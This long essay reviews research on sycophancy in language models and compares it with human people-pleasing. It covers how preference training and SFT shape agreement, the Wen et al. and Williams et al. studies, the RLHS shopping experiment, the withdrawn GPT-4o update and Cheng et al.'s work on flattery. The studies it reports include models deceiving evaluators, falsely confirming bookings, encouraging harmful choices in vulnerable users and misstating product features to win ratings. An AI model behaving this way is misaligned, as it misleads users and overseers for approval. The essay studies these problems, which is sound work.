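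Sharma and colleagues found reason to suspect that preference training contributes to sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each response was, and used those features to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. They also optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The same reward model selected more truthful responses when the user in the conversation explicitly asked for the truth.

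Sharma and colleagues showed that people's preferences sometimes favoured sycophancy. But all five assistants they tested had already been trained on human feedback, so the study could not show how sycophantic the assistants had been before that training.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested the published intermediate versions of three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used the rebuttal test, with maths and medical questions, and the opinion test. A third test measured social sycophancy, which here means comforting users, avoiding direct advice and accepting their framing of a problem. The table gives the scores in per cent; higher scores mean more sycophancy.

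| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
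| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average.

The SFT models scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones, but this figure slightly understates the contribution of preference training, because random answers already score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so pretraining and SFT together account for about 83% of its agreement above chance.

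The social score also hides larger changes that partly cancel out. When the Reddit community had judged the poster to be at fault, preference training made OLMo 3 comfort the poster more often (from 74% to 88% of responses) and avoid direct guidance more often (from 66% to 84%). But it also made the model accept the poster's framing less often (from 88% to 71%). A model that more often comforts people and questions their account may be more tactful without being more sycophantic.

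SFT had a much clearer effect on responses to requests for advice. The base models comforted the person asking in 22–30% of their responses, or 37–47% of the coherent ones. After SFT, the figure was 65–84%. People who answered the same questions offered comfort 19% of the time.

OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which came after preference training. If the rewards depended only on checking those answers, they did not involve an evaluator's approval.

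Yang and colleagues looked for training data that might explain these scores. They recorded a model's internal activity when it picked the answer that agreed with a user and when it picked the other answer, and called the average difference between the two a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from SFT.

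This is suggestive but can't establish the cause. The highest-scoring examples contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful tone. Counting examples also ignores the difference between two responses, which is what preference training learns from. In all three families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour this direction to some extent.

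### How firmly a model holds its answer

According to Yao and colleagues, counting changed answers also doesn't show whether a model kept its answer because the suggestion had little influence or because the model was very confident to begin with. They measured influence and confidence separately in 13 saved versions of models from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. Firmness is the natural logarithm of the odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one, before the suggestion. Push is how much the suggestion reduces that number:

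push = ln(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)) before − the same quantity after

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness. In this illustrative example, the correct answer is C and the user suggests B:

| Model | C and B before | Firmness | C and B after | Push | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% and 15% | ln 4 = 1.39 | 28% and 56% | 2.08 | Changes to B |
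| Released | 96% and 1.5% | ln 64 = 4.16 | 88% and 11% | 2.08 | Stays C |

The suggestion divides the odds of C by eight in both models. The released model was more confident in C at the start, so a researcher who only counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that it resists users better. It would be equally hard to move if C were wrong and the user were correcting it.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Training after the base stage made models two to twenty times as firm but changed their accuracy by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the suggestion came before the question, the released models changed their answers less often than the base models, but the suggestion influenced them no less.

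Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's statement influenced them more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four question sets, and in 196 of 200 cases the statement that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the released model.

This deference probably isn't a form of pleasing. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, shifted the base models' answers at least half as much as a professor's claim did. A note found on a desk also influenced them, though its writer wasn't there to please. A base model continues text, and in ordinary text a question that follows "the answer is B" probably has the answer B. But later training sometimes strengthened the deference. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the released models gave much more weight to a professor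 or the user than to a bare mention.

Giving in when a user disagrees had a different origin. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues could measure this in three base models, which mostly kept their answers. The released models generally gave in more than half the time on the answers they held least firmly, and 6–52% of the time on those they held most firmly.

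The habit of giving in was already present after SFT, before preference training. Tülu 3 gave in most often at that point, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. So the first claim is wrong about Tülu 3 if "approval" means preference training, but it could be partly right about OLMo 2.

Naming another answer had a stronger effect. The post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, even right after SFT. A user's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but it should count for less when the model has strong grounds for its answer. The released Qwen2.5 came closer to this, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

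### Why tests of the same model disagree

Three studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1, with very different results. In the rebuttal test by Yang and colleagues, which used it as the base of Tülu 3, the model gave up 59% of its correct answers. In the test by Yao and colleagues, it gave up no more than a fifth of its correct answers when the user simply objected, whatever its confidence in them, and about half when the user named another answer.

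The wording of the prompts explains much of this gap. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always named a wrong answer, and the strongest ones added an invented justification or citation. When the rebuttal followed the model's answer, the prompt for base models ended with the words "Revised Answer:". Because base models continue text, they are likely to write a different answer after those words, whoever raised the objection. The high base scores on this test and the fall after SFT are therefore poor evidence that pretraining makes models give in to people and that SFT corrects this.

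The third study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points in the opposite direction. It compared base and instruction-tuned models in five families, adding misleading cues to questions and counting how often each model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times, and the instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model's count was also under 4% of the instruction-tuned model's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this susceptibility comes largely from training after the base stage.

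Gupta and colleagues' result has limited relevance to people-pleasing because only one of the seven cues was a user suggesting an answer. The others included misleading worked examples, distracting facts and a wrong answer that the prompt falsely attributed to the model. They also compared counts rather than rates, so a base model that got fewer of the questions without cues right would have had fewer correct answers to abandon. They compared only base and finished models, so they couldn't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

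Gupta and colleagues also found traces of the user's suggestion inside the base models. They tested whether a base model's internal activity could distinguish prompts on which the instruction-tuned model had given in from prompts on which it had held firm. Given one prompt of each kind, the test identified which was which about 70% of the time when the prompts included a user's suggestion, and 54% of the time when the researchers removed it. For most of the other cues, removing the cue made little difference. This partly supports Yao and colleagues' view that the response to a claim begins in pretraining. But Yao and colleagues also found that base models followed a user's suggestion more often than released models did, and nobody has yet explained why Gupta and colleagues found the reverse.

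*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) is weak evidence on whether sycophancy begins during or after pretraining, because it does not compare training stages. When a user objected politely, Gemma 3 abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 abandoned 51.7%. Yao and colleagues cite this as a result about base models, while Blank and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that sycophancy begins after pretraining. The confusion may come from the word "Base", which in the paper's tables labels a model whose internal activity the researchers have not altered. One of the sample replies begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!", which sounds more like a finished chatbot than a base model.

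The most informative disagreement is over how much preference training increased OLMo 3's rate of giving in. Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%, while Blank and colleagues found a rise from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that the model had answered correctly, then replied with one of 11 short objections, most of which gave no reason.

OLMo 3 already gave in to Yang and colleagues' rebuttals so often that it had less room to get worse. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because the odds of giving in rose by a factor of about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' test but only about 1.15 in Yang and colleagues'. A model may learn to give in to a bare "That's wrong!" without becoming much easier to persuade with an invented citation.

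Despite the difference in size, the two studies agree that preference training made OLMo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 slightly less often. Blank and colleagues traced this contrast to the models that wrote the preference pairs. When they trained Tülu 3 on pairs like OLMo 3's, in which a large model's response was always preferred to a small model's, it gave in more than twice as often. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the data.

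A bias toward agreement in OLMo 3's preference data doesn't explain the model's rise in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used an AI judge to find pairs in which only one response endorsed the user's premise. That response was preferred 10.6% of the time when the premise was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true. Although these preferences mostly favored accuracy, the model became much more likely to abandon a correct answer.

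### How much people prefer agreement

Researchers at Meta measured people's preference for agreement in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful response, Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI judge scored how agreeable each response was:

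| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

If we ignore ties, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.36 in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are smaller than the 0.5 in the earlier worked example, though strong optimization can amplify even a small gap. They also include agreement with users who were right. In all three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable response when a user made a valid factual claim, as good evaluators should.

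The cases where the user was wrong are more relevant. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some evaluators therefore reward agreement that does the user no good, while others slightly penalize it. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (+16.3 points) than when they were low (+7.8), whereas HH-RLHF raters favoured it less. The girl's father might likewise favour agreement either more or less if he learned that she was about to choose a music college.

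In the same researchers' experiment with an AI judge, emphasizing a value instead of suppressing it increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 percentage points. They had picked 20 values out of 3,602, such as empathy and social harmony, because these seemed especially likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. When they picked values at random, emphasizing some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasizing others reduced it. Given this selection, the 2.95-point average looks more like evidence that the effect can occur than an estimate of its usual size.

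Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A conversation involving a different person also raised it, while a long passage of unrelated analysis slightly lowered it. The models had already been trained, so the extra agreement can't have come from new approval. Earlier training must have left them with a tendency to agree, which information about people strengthens, but the experiment doesn't show which stage produced it.

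### Whether approval enters through the examples

Even if choosing SFT examples doesn't count as approval, developers often use finished chatbots to write them, and people's approval may have shaped those chatbots. If a chatbot learned to flatter from people's ratings, a new model trained on its responses could copy the flattery before anyone rated the new model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that leading AI models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable share of the SFT data for the model families they tested.

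Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that sycophancy can spread this way. In one experiment, they trained OLMo 3 by SFT on only the preferred responses from its preference data, about half of which came from a single large, sycophantic chatbot. OLMo 3 then gave in more often, although the increase was less than half as large as after DPO. Copying a sycophantic model's ordinary responses can therefore pass on some of its sycophancy, even when those responses aren't obviously sycophantic. But the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot had learned sycophancy from human approval.

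Some base models may have picked up chatbot habits from their pretraining data. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 base model was the one exception among the five, following misleading cues about 1.5 times as often as its instruction-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. In Yao and colleagues' test, it was also the only measurable base model that gave in to a bare objection more than 20% of the time, and it did so only on its less firmly held answers. Both results fit this explanation, but one unusual model isn't enough to establish that the data were responsible.

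Chatbot conversations in the training data probably can't explain the earliest findings. Perez et al. and Wei et al. found that base models tended to agree with users, and developers had trained those models before such conversations were common online. The models more likely learned to agree from people's writing, in which a person who states an opinion often gets a sympathetic reply.

Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of the same base model, one on SFT examples written by people told only to be accurate and the other on a preference-trained chatbot's answers to the same prompts. If only the second copy became sycophantic, approval would be a plausible indirect cause, because it had shaped the chatbot. But the second copy would have learned to flatter by imitation, like the children who told white lies after watching an adult do so, rather than by winning approval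 itself.

### Small models and artificial raters

The models in these stage-by-stage comparisons are small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in the studies by Yang, Blank and Gupta and their colleagues. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish versions from intermediate stages of training, so outside researchers can't run the same tests on those models. Yao and colleagues tested some larger versions of Llama and Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found similar patterns of firmness and push. But a commercial developer's data and methods may matter more than the size of its models.

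A more serious problem for testing the first claim is that little of the "preference training" in these studies used people's preferences. Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data consisted of pairs of large-model and small-model responses that nobody judged. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in a similar number of pairs, and a GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. The small average effect that Yang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer rewarded a model for pleasing its users.

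## Models optimized for users' reactions

If the second claim is true, training a model on people's reactions will improve those reactions even when the people are no better off. To test this, researchers need to measure both how an evaluator reacted to a response and whether the response helped them. Tests that count how often a model agrees with a user don't measure either of these.

### Wrong answers that look right

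*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so approving a wrong answer was a mistake, not politeness.

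They compared the models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of whether an argued answer was correct and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

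| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of correctness | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the share that was correct barely changed. The trained models' mistakes became harder to spot. Their wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests students wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. Before this training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easier to find.

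The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning alone.

However, the evaluators had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed, so they often had to rely on the model's argument. They also had no opinion for the model to flatter. The girl would be doing something similar if she learned to play quickly and confidently through the bars she gets wrong, because her father, listening from the kitchen, notices hesitation more than wrong notes.

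### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Before rating a reply, users tell a model much more about themselves than paid evaluators usually do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

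They built four settings where they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

- Users in a therapy-style chat said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they went ahead, they had a good experience at first and rated later replies more highly.
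- Users asked political questions that revealed their views, and liked agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was giving the harmful replies that earned high ratings. In the booking setting, it told users that their tickets were booked when they weren't, as Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation would predict. In the political setting, the model often agreed with users even before this training, and it came to agree with even extreme views.

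These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users. They show what a model can learn from users who reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do so. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic.

They therefore reran the therapy setting with mostly sensible users. Only the simulated users described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, and the rest were described as independent. Even when just 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It did so even when the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so other cues were enough to tell the groups apart.

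This result shows that a small change in average sycophancy after preference training can't rule out a large effect on particular users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests and often found little change from the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, they found no difference.

In another experiment, a second model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began to discourage users from travelling, such as by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This change happened over repeated rounds of training, as replies that avoided both the filter and a thumbs-down became more common. That process doesn't require the model to have a plan, although the result resembles a person changing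 tactics to get the same approval.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning is weak evidence of why the model gave the advice, because what a model writes may not reflect what produced its answer. A developer who read only the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model was serving users' interests.

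### Ratings before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when the evaluator gave the rating. In their main setting, a chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot could see what was known about each product's features, but a shopper who needed an 8K television, for instance, had to ask which models had that resolution.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had decided what to buy and learned something about how the purchase turned out. In both cases, a larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings. Both versions used the same starting model, shopping tasks and training method.

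This comparison nearly isolates what the second claim is about. A rating at the end of the conversation records the shopper's reaction, while one given after the outcome, when she knows more, better reflects her interests. If the first chatbot misleads shoppers and the second does not, the difference can't come from pretraining, the type of task or reinforcement itself.

Liang and colleagues also explain why the timing should matter. Right after the conversation, a shopper rates the value she expects, which depends on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making her too optimistic. If she gives the rating once she has the television, she can judge its resolution for herself, and the chatbot can affect that rating mainly by helping her make a better choice.

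To see whether real people would react the same way, the researchers recruited 200 participants to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after they learned whether the product met their requirement, and buyers could then return it. The researchers also scored each outcome. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.8.

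| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, even though the two chatbots look equally good in the first row. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the shopper that none of them was suitable.

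This supports the second claim for models trained in this way. It also limits the first claim. Both chatbots learned from approval that depended on their behaviour, but one learned to give misleading advice and the other much more honest advice, because the evaluator knew more in one case than in the other when she gave her approval.

The experiment is less informative about flattery, because it varied what evaluators knew about the outcome, not how much they enjoyed agreement. A user who knows that her business plan leaves out the rent may still like being told it is brilliant, and might rate that praise highly even in hindsight. Liang and colleagues ran a general test of sycophancy, in which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained on later ratings 0.667. These differences go in the expected direction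 but are small compared with those in shopping advice.

The participants weren't spending their own money either, and the researchers had told them what they needed. Someone who had wanted a particular television for months might defend a poor purchase instead of returning it, which would make her later rating a worse guide to her interests than the ratings in this study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

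A few months after this study, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In the first of two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described the update's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

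The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about the training. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including some intended to improve the use of memory and include more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

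The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, whose reactions compared favourably with those of other users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

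The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, including harmful ones, and users, AI experts and former executives raised concerns. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users of the free service got the old version back first.

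The thumbs-up signal, which added users' approval to the reward, may well have made the model a flatterer, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. But several things changed at once, so this was not a clean natural experiment. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". In some cases, memory had also made sycophancy worse.

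To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions with only some of the changes. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would take eight models. Neither explanation includes such a comparison, so the incident can't show how much sycophancy the thumbs-up signal caused, or whether it would have caused any without the other changes.

It is better evidence that favourable reactions can hide a problem. Users in the trial liked the model, but within days of the full release OpenAI decided it was unacceptable. The complaints that followed were also reactions, so the case does not fully separate users' reactions from their interests. Perhaps people enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it, as OpenAI's first explanation suggests, or perhaps most users still enjoyed it while a smaller group objected. Ratings from the same users over time would help to distinguish these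 possibilities, but OpenAI did not publish any.

### Flattery and willingness to apologize

Most chatbot conversations have no outcome as easy to score as a television's resolution. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot's reply may affect how they treat the other person, and the user may never connect the result with the advice. In a 2026 *Science* paper on such conversations, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

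The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The paper's own figures imply that this is a difference of 49 percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it as a relative difference and reported that a model was 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view.

On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' average as 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or 87%, because the chart's caption describes each bar as the difference from the human baseline. A relative increase of 48% would put the models' average at about 58%.

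The Reddit posts show more clearly that the 49% is a difference in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human baseline was 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, which can't be expressed as a relative increase from 0%. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers the general advice prompts and the Reddit posts together. Averaging the two differences, 48 and 51 points, weighted by the number of prompts in each set (3,027 and 2,000), gives 49.2. On general advice, the models therefore endorsed users' actions a little more than twice as often as people did.

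That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 87% counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests (29%). In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that when they counted the unclear replies in other ways, models still endorsed actions much more often than people did. Second, the 0% baseline follows from the choice of posts. A randomly chosen Reddit reader would sometimes side with the writer, so the gap between a model and an ordinary person is probably smaller than 51 points.

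The tested models included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from five months before the April update that OpenAI withdrew. Even before that update, therefore, GPT-4o was siding with people whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had found the writer at fault. They read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

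| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These are relative differences between average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, the absolute differences were about one point for being right and half a point for repair. Neither a friendlier style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply significantly changed either effect.

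Participants liked the replies that took their side. In the live chat, they rated the quality of the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more. Stanford University reports that participants considered both kinds of chatbot equally objective, so many may not have recognized the flattery.

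This evidence about evaluators bears on the second claim. Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulations that some users would reward bad advice, whereas Cheng and colleagues found real people who gave higher ratings to a chatbot that made them less willing to apologize. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward that effect. But the experiments didn't include this training. The researchers told the chatbot to flatter, so the results can't show where its usual flattery comes from.

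In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They describe no version that gave its honest opinion. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more certain. Users may also have trusted the flattering chatbot more partly because they disliked one that condemned them whatever they said.

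It is also unclear whether an apology would have helped these users. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be wrong in the imagined quarrels, but for the real ones the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. Someone whose friend had treated her badly might have been right not to apologize. The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with them to find out whether they made up with the other person or were glad of the advice.

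In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect of affirming replies on users. Meng described sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" derived from users (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). That fits the mathematics of preference training, although the experiments did not test it. Meng also raised questions about method. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

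This concession affects the 49-point gap more than it affects the experiments. The gap measures how much more models affirm people than humans do, so it depends on which humans the researchers choose. The experiments found that people preferred replies that made them less willing to apologize, and that finding holds regardless of the choice.

### A parent's pleasure and a parent's interests

A comparable test for a child would measure both how pleased her father is by what she tells him and whether it serves his interests. The family surveys did not compare the two, so they can't show how often what pleases parents differs from what serves their interests.

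The harm done by the girl's habit of saying what pleases her father depends on how often that differs from what is in his interests. If they differ in one conversation out of a hundred, her habit would rarely harm him and would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary helpfulness. If they differ in one out of five, he is badly misinformed about his own daughter. She pleases him equally often in both cases, and a questionnaire about how driven she feels might give the same score.

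Sun and colleagues' experiment with the painting competition comes closest to the right comparison. But the researchers created the conflict between pleasing the artist and helping her, so the experiment can't show how often such conflicts arise at home. They also decided for themselves what would help her.

Liang and colleagues' method would avoid the second problem because it lets the evaluator judge the outcome. A researcher could ask parents to rate how pleased they were with something their child had told them. With the child's agreement, the researcher could then reveal what the child had said in private and ask for a second rating. The girl's father might give her "yes" a 5 when he hears it and a 2 when he learns that she has been bored for a year. The share of ratings that fell sharply, across many families and ordinary conversations, would estimate how often reaction and interests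 diverge.

The second rating would sometimes stay high even after a lie. A father who learns that his daughter only pretended to like the birthday present he gave her may be touched that she tried. If he still gives a high rating once he knows the facts, the lie did not harm him under the definition of interests used for the shoppers. He would probably feel differently about her pretending to like the piano lessons, because he is still paying for them.

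He also differs from a paid rater, who may never find out what a response led to. If the girl gives up the piano at fourteen, her father will have something like a rating in hindsight, and he may become warier of an eager "yes" from her younger brother. But he may blame the teacher, or decide that she lost interest only recently. In Liang and colleagues' study, the shopper learned straight away whether the television was the right one and knew which chatbot had recommended it.

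## Evidence on whether the child or the model wants approval

If the girl's father learns that she has been bored for a year, he can judge whether her "yes" was good for him, but he still won't know why she said it. She may have wanted him to think well of her. She may have feared his temper and wanted his approval only to stay safe, in which case she would have been just as content if he had left the house. Or saying "yes" may have become automatic from repetition. If so, the third claim, that the one who pleases wants approval, is false of her.

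### Fawning in Walker's practice

Walker developed his idea of the fawn response while treating adults whose parents had attacked and shamed them for showing any interests of their own. He believes these clients are often reacting to an emotional flashback, a sudden return of childhood fear that can be triggered by something minor. They then give up what they wanted because they fear an attack if they aren't ingratiating enough.

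Walker writes in *The 4Fs* that fawning is also a way to get a little attachment. But the people he describes hide behind a helpful manner and reveal little of themselves, which protects them from a deeper rejection. Someone who wanted others to like her as she is would have to risk that rejection. Some of his clients lose track of what they want as soon as they think of stating a preference, so a girl like that couldn't tell a researcher that the piano bores her, even in private.

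Walker reports that many clients understand why they give in but still do so at the next disagreement. He has them practise asserting themselves while staying aware of the fear. Giving in despite understanding why fits a fear-driven habit better than a plan to win affection, since someone with such a plan might drop it once they saw it no longer worked.

Case reports like these can show that a pattern exists and suggest a cause, but not how many children of frightening parents become people-pleasers, because those who turned out differently have no reason to see a therapist about people-pleasing. Walker gives no counts and has no comparison group. He also teaches clients his theory as part of treatment, so their later accounts of childhood fear are not independent evidence for it.

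The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any life history would fit it. A bad childhood may lead to fighting, fleeing, freezing, fawning or a mixture, depending on the kind of abuse, birth order and genes. Walker thinks that extreme neglect can produce fawning without any attack, and that people with good enough parents also fawn when it suits the situation.

### Appeasing a captor or a violent partner

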